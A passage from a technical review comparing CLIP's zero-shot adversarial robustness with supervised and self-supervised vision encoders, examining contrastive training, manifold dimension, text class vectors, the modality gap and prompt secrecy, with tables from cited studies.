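RoZ's encoders date from 2021, and direct comparisons of newer ones are scarce. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* comes closest in its choice of models, testing 36 networks, including SigLIP 2. It reports average attack success rates of 27.9% for models trained on image-text pairs, 28.4% for models trained on unlabeled images, and 34.3% for supervised models. But these figures, like its rankings of individual encoders, mostly reflect visible alterations to the image rather than small pixel changes computed from the target's gradients.

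The groups also differ in size and training data. The study finds that the success rate falls by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. By that estimate, size alone would produce the 6.4-point gap between the supervised models and those trained on image-text pairs if the supervised models were a third as large. The researchers conclude that the type of training matters little compared with model size and data quality.

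Recent work on defences mostly compares defended CLIP with undefended CLIP rather than with supervised classifiers. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), for example, uses undefended CLIP as the baseline for test-time defences. Under attack, the undefended ViT-L/14's average accuracy on fine-grained datasets falls from 84.2% to 0.3%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, tested 38 systems, including ordinary classifiers and vision-language models on ImageNet. They aimed to predict robustness without running an attack, by measuring how well the pattern of a model's gradient follows the visible structure of the image. They ranked the two kinds of model separately and did not compare them.

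Their reference test would still suit such a comparison. They keep only the images that every model in a pool classifies correctly, so all models start at 100% accuracy, and then attack those images with 50-step PGD. If the pool included a supervised ViT and a recent CLIP-style encoder, differences in clean accuracy would no longer distort the result as they do in RoZ. The remaining images would be easier than average, since every model classifies them correctly, and the perturbation budget would have to be well below 8/255 for either model to have any accuracy left to compare.

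## Whether contrastive training makes an encoder more fragile

On ImageNet, white-box attacks fool zero-shot CLIP with smaller changes than supervised networks of the same architecture require. One possible cause is CLIP's contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-text pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. But CLIP also differs from those networks in its head, its training data, and details of its architecture and preprocessing.

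Some of these differences should help CLIP. Its ResNets use average pooling near the input, where the standard ResNet-50 uses max pooling. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, this change alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy test images by 0.7 to 15.8 points across five datasets. If average pooling also helps against attacks, it can't be why CLIP's ResNets are more fragile on ImageNet.

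More training data might help CLIP too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* estimates that attack success rate falls 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training images. By that estimate, going from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to CLIP's 400 million would lower the rate by about 8 points. However, the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the fall may not be due to data alone. The attacks were also mostly visible alterations, so the effect of more data on robustness to small pixel changes remains unknown.

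Image-only experiments can better isolate the effect of the training objective, because researchers can train the same architecture on the same images, once with class labels and once with a contrastive loss.

### The uniformity argument

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that contrastive training without labels makes a network more sensitive to small changes. Their main example is SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each photograph. For one copy, the loss is

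$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}+\sum_i e^{z\cdot z_i^{-}/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is the copy's normalised embedding, $z^+$ that of the other copy, and the $z_i^-$ those of other images in the batch. This is one row of CLIP's training table with a second copy of the image in place of the caption. The temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of CLIP's scale $s$.

SimCLR trains without labels, so it treats every other image as a negative, including images of the same class, which Gupta and colleagues call false negatives. The loss therefore pushes two photographs of dogs apart, and it pushes hardest on the most similar pairs. If the embedding $z$ of a dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with another dog and 0.3 with a truck, then at $\tau=0.1$ the loss pushes $z$ away from the other dog about 150 times as hard as from the truck. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive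 Loss* (2020) links lower temperatures to a more even spread of embeddings.

According to Gupta and colleagues, this repulsion spreads the images evenly over the sphere of possible embeddings. They cite Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, who showed in 2020 that for very large batches the loss separates into one term that draws copies of the same image together and another that favours an even spread. In an even spread, each class occupies a large region that borders on others, whereas supervised training can shrink each class to a tight cluster with space around it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that evenly spread images lie closer to a class border, so a smaller perturbation can move them across it.

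Class separation on CIFAR-10 can be measured by dividing the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. This ratio was 1.98 for a contrastive network trained with labels and 1.19 for one trained without them. A ratio of 1 would mean that images of the same class were, on average, no closer together than images of different classes.

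The mathematical argument for weaker separation is less convincing. It assumes that each of $C$ classes occupies $1/C$ of the sphere's surface and each of $N$ images occupies $1/N$, then treats the ratio of these areas as a ratio of distances. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the area ratio is 5,000, but on a sphere in 128 dimensions, a common size for such embeddings, the corresponding distance ratio is only about 1.07.

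Weak separation between classes doesn't by itself make a network fragile. A network with half the margin between classes is just as robust if the same pixel change moves its embedding half as far, and the ratio of class distances doesn't measure how far the embedding moves.

### Training with and without labels

To test the argument, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with nearly identical image augmentations and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy before and after AutoAttack at 1/255.

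| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy loss | 95.4 → 18.6 | 74.9 → 13.6 |
| Labels, contrastive loss | 95.5 → 24.3 | 76.3 → 11.9 |
| No labels, contrastive loss | 92.7 → 13.7 | 68.9 → 8.7 |
| No labels, contrastive loss, likely false negatives removed | 93.5 → 19.3 | not reported |

The contrastive network trained without labels was the least robust on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The one that used labels to avoid pushing apart images of the same class (false negatives) was more robust than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and slightly less robust on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the fragility comes from false negatives rather than from contrastive training in general.

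The last row gives the most direct evidence. Gupta and colleagues stopped treating two images as a negative pair when their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.99 to 0.7 as the embeddings became more reliable. Robust accuracy rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing just over half the gap to the contrastive network trained with labels and reaching about the same level as the ordinary classifier.

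The ImageNet tests used networks that others had already trained, so the training was less closely matched. AutoAttack at 0.25/255 removed 79% of a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy, 94% of SimCLR's and 86% of SwAV's. SwAV has no negative pairs, but it assigns images to clusters of equal size, which also encourages an even spread. BYOL, which learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, uses neither negative pairs nor clusters and lost 77%. Among transformers, the contrastive MoCoV3 lost 64% and the supervised ViT-B/16 lost 42%.

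### A broader test with mixed results

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* explicitly contradicts these findings. It compares a supervised ResNet-50 with seven ResNet-50s whose encoders were trained without labels, using 18 attacks that compute a perturbation for each image and 16 universal ones. The seven include DINO, which, like BYOL, learns from a copy of itself, and Barlow Twins and VICReg, which penalize embedding entries for carrying the same information.

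*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) lists the result of every attack. The table shows the share of clean ImageNet accuracy that each network lost. The PGD column is for 40 steps at 0.25/255.

| Network | Uses negative pairs | PGD (%) | Per-image attacks (%) | Universal attacks (%) | All 34 attacks (%) |
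|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | no | 54 | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| SimCLR | yes | 61 | 61 | 44 | 53 |
| MoCoV3 | yes | 43 | 54 | 36 | 46 |
| BYOL | no | 47 | 56 | 39 | 48 |
| DINO | no | 66 | 64 | 44 | 55 |
| SwAV | no | 64 | 63 | 50 | 57 |
| Barlow Twins | no | 40 | 54 | 43 | 49 |
| VICReg | no | 40 | 54 | 42 | 48 |

In the last column, MoCoV3 is the most robust network, and SimCLR is slightly more robust than the supervised one. SimCLR's lead over the supervised network comes entirely from the universal attacks. Under per-image attacks, like those Gupta and colleagues used, SimCLR lost more accuracy than the supervised network.

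The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, PGD did more damage to SimCLR and SwAV than to the supervised ResNet-50, and less damage to BYOL than to the ResNet-50. They reached opposite findings on MoCoV3 because they compared different architectures. Gupta and colleagues compared a MoCoV3 transformer with a supervised transformer, while Çağatan and colleagues compared a MoCoV3 ResNet with a supervised ResNet and tested no supervised transformer. Both report the same accuracy for the MoCoV3 transformer under FGSM, 46.69% at 0.25/255 and 13.21% at 1/255.

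MoCoV3's ResNet is still a counterexample to the claim that contrastive training without labels always makes a network more fragile. However, Çağatan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, a stronger attack that might narrow MoCoV3's lead. In the earlier study, BYOL's advantage over the supervised ResNet-50 shrank from seven points under PGD to two under AutoAttack. DINO is a different kind of counterexample, because it has no negative pairs yet lost the most accuracy under per-image attacks.

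### What the average hides

The average over all 34 attacks gives equal weight to attacks that do almost nothing and attacks that reduce accuracy to almost zero. Changing a single pixel lowered the supervised network's accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.3%, while the EADEN attack left every network with 0% and C&W left none with more than 0.2%. These attacks pull all the averages towards the middle and barely help to rank the networks.

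A few attacks of intermediate strength can therefore determine the ranking. SSP, a universal attack that distorts the network's internal features, left the supervised network with 9.4% accuracy and SimCLR with 35.1%. Without SSP, their average accuracy losses would be almost the same, at 53.7% for the supervised network and 53.5% for SimCLR. MoCoV3's lead is larger and doesn't depend on a single attack.

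Averages also hide differences between datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the networks kept their ImageNet encoders and received new linear probes, PGD with a budget of 0.25/255 removed 60% of the supervised network's accuracy, 64% of MoCoV3's and 75% of SimCLR's. Averaged over all attacks, the order reverses, with losses of 72%, 69% and 68% respectively. Some of these attacks clearly failed. FGSM left Barlow Twins with 33.0% accuracy at 0.25/255 but 53.8% at 1/255, although a larger budget should do more damage.

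Other training choices can matter more than the type of loss. Three versions of MoCo, all contrastive, lost an average of 71%, 52% and 46% on ImageNet. The second version added a small nonlinear network, called a projector, between the encoder and the loss, and used stronger image alterations. It did much better than the first against universal attacks but hardly any better against per-image ones. The third added another small network and used larger batches. Because several things changed at once, the comparison can't show exactly how much each contributed.

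*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* also tests the idea of weak class separation. The distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 did not explain which networks were more robust. A better predictor was how much the linear head magnified changes in the direction of the features, which it measures as

$$D=\frac{\text{mean of }1-\cos(l,l')}{\text{mean of }1-\cos(h,h')},$$

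where $h$ and $l$ are the features and class scores of the clean image, and $h'$ and $l'$ those of the attacked one. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy under FGSM, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. This suggests that the head contributes to fragility even when the encoder stays frozen. The evidence comes from only eight networks and a one-step attack, though.

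### From image pairs to captions

A clear result for SimCLR or MoCoV3 would not settle the question for CLIP, because CLIP's loss compares images with captions rather than with other images, and captions contain some of the information that labels provide. If two photographs in a batch both have the caption "a photo of a dog", CLIP treats each photograph as a mismatch for the other's caption and pushes it away from that caption. But the two captions have the same embedding, so the loss also pulls both images toward it. Once both images match that embedding equally well, and much better than the rest of the batch does, the push and the pull cancel. SimCLR also pushes two dog photographs apart, but it gives them no shared target to offset the push.

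Most real captions differ. One dog photograph might be captioned "Rex at the beach" and another "our new puppy", and CLIP pushes each image away from the other's caption. False negatives still occur, but they probably push images apart less directly than in SimCLR.

CLIP's embeddings also lack the even spread that the argument assumes. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) shows that image and text embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred on the origin. Evenly spread image embeddings would have an average pairwise cosine similarity of about zero, but in CLIP the similarity between unrelated photographs is usually clearly positive. Levi and Gilboa link this shape to false negatives, which are more common for frequent subjects and make the correct match less certain. In their account, the off-centre shells help CLIP place embeddings according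 to that uncertainty.

The classes could still lie close together on such a shell, so this finding rules out only the even spread and not the weak separation. Two other features of CLIP might make contrastive training more harmful than it is in image-only methods:

- SimCLR applies its loss after a projector that users discard before they add a classifier, so the loss shapes the features they keep only indirectly. CLIP's zero-shot head uses the same embeddings that the loss acts on.
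- SimCLR learns to give recoloured and distorted copies of an image similar embeddings, which may also make it less sensitive to small pixel changes. OpenAI altered CLIP's training images only by random cropping.

Any harm may also be reversible, since the caption-trained ViT-Base in *Battle of the Backbones* was more robust than its supervised counterparts after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning changed both the encoder and the head, so the result doesn't show how fragile the encoder was beforehand.

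### How much of image space a class occupies

A newer explanation applies to supervised networks and CLIP alike. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. They call this set of images the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

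$$M_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p_c(x)>0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values in an image and $p_c(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. People would call only a tiny part of this set "cat", for example. The rest mostly looks like noise.

To sample the manifold, the researchers start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient to raise the class probability past the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

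The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the result is 50. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% further in 500. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

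The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, but about 10 for real images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

### From dimension to distance

A set that extends in nearly every direction leaves little room to be far away from it. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise for an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ placed at random in image space. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is

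$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term adds $1/6$ for each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent, because two random pixel values differ by $1/6$ on average when squared. The second is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions if it is too small to reach the image.

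In their simulation with CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, so the $L_2$ distance falls from about 22 to 7. This simple model shows why higher dimension brings other classes closer, but it doesn't explain why adversarial examples are as close as they are, since a perturbation of 8/255 has an $L_2$ norm of at most 1.74.

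The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds of lower dimension, and random images had to change more to reach those manifolds. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the value for real images. The relationship between robust accuracy and dimension isn't exact, since one network with 43% robust accuracy had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the fragile classifier's.

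The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. If a small change to random noise is enough to reach a class, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their participation ratio is automatically high. For pure noise with $D$ independent values, the participation ratio estimated from $N$ samples is about $D/(1+D/N)$. For a million CIFAR-10-sized images, that is 3,063, nearly equal to the figure for the fragile network. The measured dimension and the distance to the manifold are therefore not independent evidence.

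### Estimates for CLIP and supervised networks

Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as part of a supervised network's manifold for a class if the network gave that class a probability above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 or 0.8 on ImageNet. For CLIP, they instead required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and prompt embeddings, regardless of the image's similarity to other prompts. This threshold is about twice what a matching photograph usually scores, so an ordinary photograph of a cat lies outside CLIP's "cat" manifold.

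| Image size | Supervised network | Participation ratio | CLIP, participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | about 2,650 |
| 224 by 224 | ResNet-50 | over 130,000 | over 135,000 |

The large-image test used CLIP's ViT-B/32 and prompts for scenes such as a bedroom, while the ResNet-50 test used nine ImageNet classes. Real images had a ratio of about 20 in both tests. For CLIP, the manifold for a prompt of random letters had about the same dimension as those for meaningful prompts, so the estimate depends little on whether the prompt describes anything.

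If lower dimension means greater robustness, the small-image results favour CLIP and the large-image results favour the ResNet-50. Neither difference is reliable. CLIP's lower dimension at 32 by 32 could come from its strict threshold, which forces the samples further from the starting noise. At 224 by 224, both estimates are lower bounds, and pure noise would give about 131,000 with a million samples and 135,000 with 1.3 million, so a modest difference in sample size could explain the whole gap.

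The account thus gives a reason why both kinds of model would be fragile but doesn't clearly predict which is more fragile. A fairer comparison would use the same classes, probability threshold and number of samples for both, but both manifolds might still nearly fill image space. Their dimensions would then do little to explain why RoZ found smaller minimal perturbations for CLIP on ImageNet.

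## What the text-prompted classifier adds to the vulnerability

Zero-shot CLIP is more fragile than supervised networks under white-box attacks on ImageNet. Contrastive training doesn't clearly explain the difference, so part of it may come from the text-prompted classifier. This classifier uses text embeddings as its class vectors. They lie close to one another and far from the image embeddings, and researchers have blamed both properties for CLIP's fragility. Keeping the prompts secret could help the defender, though, because an attacker who doesn't know them may compute the wrong perturbation.

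### Crowded class vectors

In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's class vectors are close together. For the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, the average cosine between two vectors was 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the model. Random sentences from Wikipedia also gave a high average, so the wording of the prompts is not the cause. They argue that vectors this close together lie near the decision boundary, which could leave more room for adversarial examples.

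As evidence, they trained a new ResNet-18 on attacked CIFAR-100 images to align each image with the fixed vector of its class. With CLIP's class vectors, accuracy rose slowly. After 200 epochs it was still far below the accuracy with vectors chosen to lie as far apart as possible, whose average cosine was −0.01.

The reward could explain the slow progress. If 100 vectors have an average cosine of 0.76 with one another, their normalised mean has an average cosine of about 0.87 with them. A network that maps every image to that mean gets most of the reward without telling any classes apart.

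For a frozen encoder, crowding alone makes no difference. Suppose that every class vector has the same component along a shared direction $p$:

$$w_k=c\,p+s\,e_k,\qquad c^2+s^2=1,$$

where $e_k$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $p$. The true class's lead over rival $k$ is then

$$u\cdot(w_y-w_k)=s\;u\cdot(e_y-e_k).$$

The shared component cancels out of every lead. At an average cosine of 0.76, $s$ is about 0.49 if the $e_k$ are unrelated on average, so removing the shared component and rescaling the vectors to length 1 would double every lead and its gradient. In the earlier example of the dog, the lead would grow from 0.04 to 0.08 and the gradient's $L_1$ norm from 40 to 80, so the attacker would still need a change of 0.001.

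Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly spread the vectors out, turning them away from their common centre until the average cosine fell to between 0.20 and 0.25. If all the vectors start at the same angle to the centre, this step leaves every prediction unchanged, and any gain in robustness must come from training an encoder on the new vectors. Real class vectors start at slightly different angles, so this holds only approximately.

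A fairer measure of closeness to the border is the angle $\theta$ through which the image embedding has to turn to reach it:

$$\sin\theta=\frac{u\cdot(w_y-w_k)}{\|w_y-w_k\|}.$$

Dividing by the distance between the text vectors removes the effect of crowding, and omitting this step can reverse the meaning of a result. In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder with a budget of 8/255. They found a correlation of −0.685 between the similarity of the true class to its strongest rival and the rival's lead after the attack, and concluded that similar classes suffer more. But a larger lead means a worse error, so the negative correlation means that the rival's lead was smaller when the two classes were more similar. Geometry alone would produce this pattern, because the lead cannot exceed the distance between the two text vectors, which is 0.77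 for a cosine of 0.7 and 0.45 for a cosine of 0.9.

### Borders that nobody fitted to the images

A better argument is that the prompts set the zero-shot head's decision boundaries, whereas training a linear probe moves its boundaries away from the labelled images. CLIP's training loss does little to create a wide margin between similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, because most of the other captions in a batch describe something quite different from the image.

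Some photographs lie very close to a decision boundary before any attack. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay et al., 2026) reports that changing the prompt template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. In the paper's example, CLIP labels an ImageNet photograph "dog" when the prompts begin with "a photo of a" and "frog" when they begin with "photograph of the".

Changing the class vectors can also change robustness, even when the encoder stays the same. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the words around the class name with vectors learned from 16 labelled images per class. They learned one set from clean images and another from attacked images. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the set learned from attacked images had 3.5 points higher robust accuracy and 2.3 points lower clean accuracy than the other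 set. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite image, its robust accuracy was 16.8 points higher and its clean accuracy 4.4 points lower. These tests used TeCoA, the version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet images, so an unmodified encoder might respond differently.

Fitting the decision boundaries to clean images doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust. A probe can use any feature that separates its training images, including those that tiny pixel changes easily alter. In RoZ, supervised ResNets with probes did worse on CIFAR-10 under a direct query attack than CLIP's ResNets with the zero-shot head. When Wang and colleagues reworded the prompts for higher clean accuracy in CLIP-Auto, CLIP's robustness barely changed.

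*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) builds each class vector by averaging several descriptions written by a language model, and gives a theoretical argument that its method produces larger margins. As with crowded vectors, a larger margin helps only if its gradient doesn't grow in proportion.

### Room between images and texts

Freiberger and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to the modality gap, which keeps the cosine similarity between photographs and their captions low. They argue that this limit applies only to natural images, so an attacker who searches beyond natural images can find one that matches a text better than any real photograph does. Their fooling images became less effective when they reduced the gap.

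Ordinary adversarial examples also have abnormally high cosine similarity to words for the wrong class. *CLIPure* (2025) found this by comparing image embeddings with the embeddings of a large set of words. When the words were ranked by their similarity to a clean image, the similarity changed little from one rank to the next.

But an attack doesn't need this room to change a label. The dog in the earlier example had a lead of 0.04, and an attacker can erase that lead while every cosine stays near 0.25. The high cosines in *CLIPure* most likely show how far an attack moves the embedding after the label has changed, so they matter more for image search than for classification.

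A mathematical analysis by Chowers and colleagues supports a stronger objection. They trace the gap between image and text embeddings to the start of training, when the untrained encoders place images and texts in two tight, separate clusters. They predict that the contrastive loss first shrinks each cluster along the line between the two. After that, under their assumptions, the loss has no gradient along this line, so training aligns images with texts only in the other directions. This leaves a nearly constant offset between the clusters, perpendicular to the differences within each.

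Let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to all the differences between class vectors, so that $v\cdot w_k$ is the same for every class. Moving all the class vectors by $\alpha v$ changes the squared distance from an image embedding $u$ to class $k$ as follows:

$$\|u-(w_k+\alpha v)\|^2=\|u-w_k\|^2-2\alpha\,v\cdot(u-w_k)+\alpha^2\|v\|^2.$$

The added terms are the same for every class, so they don't change which class is nearest. This holds for any $u$, including the embedding of an attacked image, so closing the gap this way leaves every adversarial example as successful as before.

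Chowers and colleagues prove that closing the gap between image and text embeddings makes predictions more stable under noise in the text embeddings. Such noise tilts the decision boundary around the midpoint between two class vectors, and the tilt moves the boundary more at greater distances from that midpoint. Bringing images and texts closer together therefore reduces the shift. The researchers confirmed the effect with random noise, coarsely rounded embeddings and rephrased answers to questions about images. A pixel attack, however, leaves the text vectors unchanged and moves the image embedding by some amount $e$. This changes the lead of class $y$ over class $k$ by $e\cdot(w_y-w_k)$, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

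The gap's direction is not perfectly perpendicular in real models, so Chowers and colleagues adjust it before shifting the texts, because the shift would otherwise move the borders. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved images and texts towards each other along the unadjusted gap vector $g$, which points from the average text to the average image. Before normalisation, this adds $-\alpha\,g\cdot w_k$ to the score of class $k$, which favours some classes over others. With a strong correction, the favoured classes received more predictions (rank correlations of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on ImageNet). As the gap shrank, accuracy averaged over ten datasets first rose and then fell.

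Sato and colleagues ran no attacks, but their result implies that an inexact shift widens the margins of some images and narrows those of others. The gap could still affect labels indirectly, since closing it by retraining also changes the image encoder. However, there is little evidence that the gap directly causes wrong labels under small perturbations.

### Ten classes or a thousand

Under an untargeted attack, adding classes to the list can reduce robust accuracy and the minimal perturbation, but cannot increase either. If a wrong class already outscores the true class on an attacked image, it still does after the list grows. The reduction tends to be larger when the new classes score close to the true class.

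Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on clean images from Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on 16 datasets. The table shows some of their results before and after 100 steps of PGD at 1/255.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean → attacked (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 animals and vehicles | 93.78 → 40.00 | 43 |
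| CIFAR-10 | 10 animals and vehicles | 84.55 → 19.92 | 24 |
| Caltech-101 | about 100 varied objects | 78.69 → 14.95 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 varied objects | 54.25 → 4.94 | 9 |
| OxfordPets | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 80.98 → 2.40 | 3 |
| PCAM | 2 kinds of tissue | 47.89 → 1.32 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000, many of them similar | 44.40 → 1.08 | 2 |
| EuroSAT | 10 kinds of land use | 24.39 → 0.05 | 0.2 |

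CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 best show the effect of the number of classes, because their photographs are the same size and come from the same collection. The encoder kept 24% of its accuracy with ten classes and 9% with a hundred. But the number of classes alone doesn't determine how much accuracy the encoder keeps. EuroSAT also has ten classes, and the encoder kept almost none of its accuracy there. It also kept far less on 37 similar breeds than on about 100 varied objects.

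How closely the images resemble CLIP's training data probably matters too. On PCAM, which has only two classes, the encoder did slightly worse than guessing even on clean images. Its correct answers there must often have been lucky, with margins so small that any attack could flip them.

The attack was probably too weak for these figures to measure true robustness, since many STL-10 images that survived PGD in tests by Yu and colleagues did not survive AutoAttack. The table is better used to compare which datasets are easier to attack.

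The length of the class list affects every kind of head, so it explains differences between datasets better than differences between CLIP and supervised classifiers. It could explain differences between the classifiers only if similar classes weaken the zero-shot head more than a trained one. That is plausible for ImageNet, where supervised networks are trained to separate more than a hundred breeds of dog, while many of the captions used to train CLIP just mention a dog. This explanation would also fit the RoZ results for ResNets, where CLIP was more fragile than the supervised networks on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Among the transformers, however, the supervised networks were more robust on both datasets.

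### When the attacker has to guess the prompts

In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (January 2021), Fort tested the effect of changing the class names after the attack. The zero-shot head used bare class names and had 87.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fort followed the gradient towards a chosen wrong class, and that class typically reached a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

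The attacked images still fooled CLIP when synonyms replaced the class labels. An airplane altered to be classified as "frog" was also classified as "toad", and an attack that changed "cat" to "dog" also changed "kitty" to "hound". Vague descriptions worked too, though much less often. In one example, an airplane altered to be classified as "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the original image matched "vehicle that flies in the air". Fort concludes that, to the model, the attacked image resembles the broad concept of the wrong class and doesn't merely exploit one label. For this experiment, Fort reports neither a perturbation budget nor the share of attacked images that also fooled CLIP with the new wording.

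Zhang, Huang and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They used PGD to lower the cosine similarity between images of six ImageNet animals and a prompt such as "a photo of a platypus", and succeeded for every image. They then scored the same images with longer descriptions written by a language model, such as one that compares a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. The attack had lowered the true class's score for only 64.8% of the images, and for only 28.6% with a method that also compares separate crops of the image with the descriptions. In both cases, it had raised the score for the rest.

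These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Fort perturbed images towards a wrong class and checked which label scored highest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues perturbed images away from one prompt and checked only the true class's score. The predicted label can change even when that score rises, if a wrong class's score rises more. The crops make the second test even harder for the attacker, who computed the perturbation for the whole image.

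How far an attack goes past the decision boundary also matters. Suppose "airplane" leads "frog" by 0.04 and the attack stops when "frog" leads by 0.022. With two classes and a logit scale of 100, that lead gives "frog" a probability of 90%. The attack has shifted the score difference by 0.062. If a new pair of names starts with the same 0.04 lead, the label changes only if at least 65% of the shift carries over to the new names. If the attack continues until "frog" leads by 0.16, 20% is enough.

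Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured how much carries over on average. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images using PGD with different objectives, and compared the results under the label prompt and under a detailed caption that another model had written for each image.

| Attack | Cosine with original image | Cosine with label prompt | Cosine with caption |
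|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| On the label prompts | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| On the captions | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| On the image embedding, without text | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |

The attack on the label prompts lowered the cosine with the label by 0.165 and the cosine with the caption by 0.110, or two-thirds as much. The attack on the caption lowered the cosine with the label only 40% as much as the cosine with the caption. So an attack on one text usually damages the match with related texts, but less than it damages the match with its target. The last row shows that an attacker can lower both cosines without using any text.

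### Attacking several descriptions at once

An attacker who is unsure of the wording can aim at several texts. The semantic-ensemble attack of Zhang, Huang and colleagues asks a language model what each class looks like and keeps the five descriptions whose embeddings best match the class name. This filter is meant to remove false descriptions, such as a dog with wings. The attack then minimises the average cosine between the image and the $M$ remaining descriptions $t_m$:

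$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}u(x+\delta)\cdot t_m.$$

Because the cosine is linear in the text vector, this average equals $u(x+\delta)\cdot\bar t$, where $\bar t$ is the mean of the description vectors, so the attack is no harder to compute than one on a single prompt. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one wording, just as an ensemble of surrogates does for one encoder. Averaging 80 templates also does not protect a user from an attacker who knows them, since the head still has only one vector per class.

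Zhang, Huang and colleagues developed the attack to produce training images for more robust encoders. Its objective omits the rival classes, so an attacker who wants a wrong label would do better to include them.

### How much the choice of prompt matters

Li, Guan and colleagues varied the user's template and the attacker's template separately. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets for a ViT-B/32 under 100-step PGD. The figures match the paper's other results for TeCoA at 4/255, so they are most likely for that encoder and not unmodified CLIP.

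| User's template | Attacker knows it (%) | Attacker uses "a photo of a [class]" (%) | Attacker uses random letters before the class name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 9.97 | 10.47 | 12.18 |
| "a photo of a [class]" | 10.40 | 10.40 | 13.61 |
| "this is a photo of a [class]" | 10.61 | 10.55 | 13.81 |
| Random letters, then the class name | 8.53 | 9.72 | 8.53 |

Guessing the wrong prompt template weakened the attack by less than one percentage point when the templates were ordinary ones, and noticeably more only when they were random letters or digits. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that a strong attack requires access to the user's prompt. Keeping the prompt secret would probably protect an unmodified encoder even less, because its images are so easy to push far past the decision boundary, and embedding attacks don't need the prompts at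 all.

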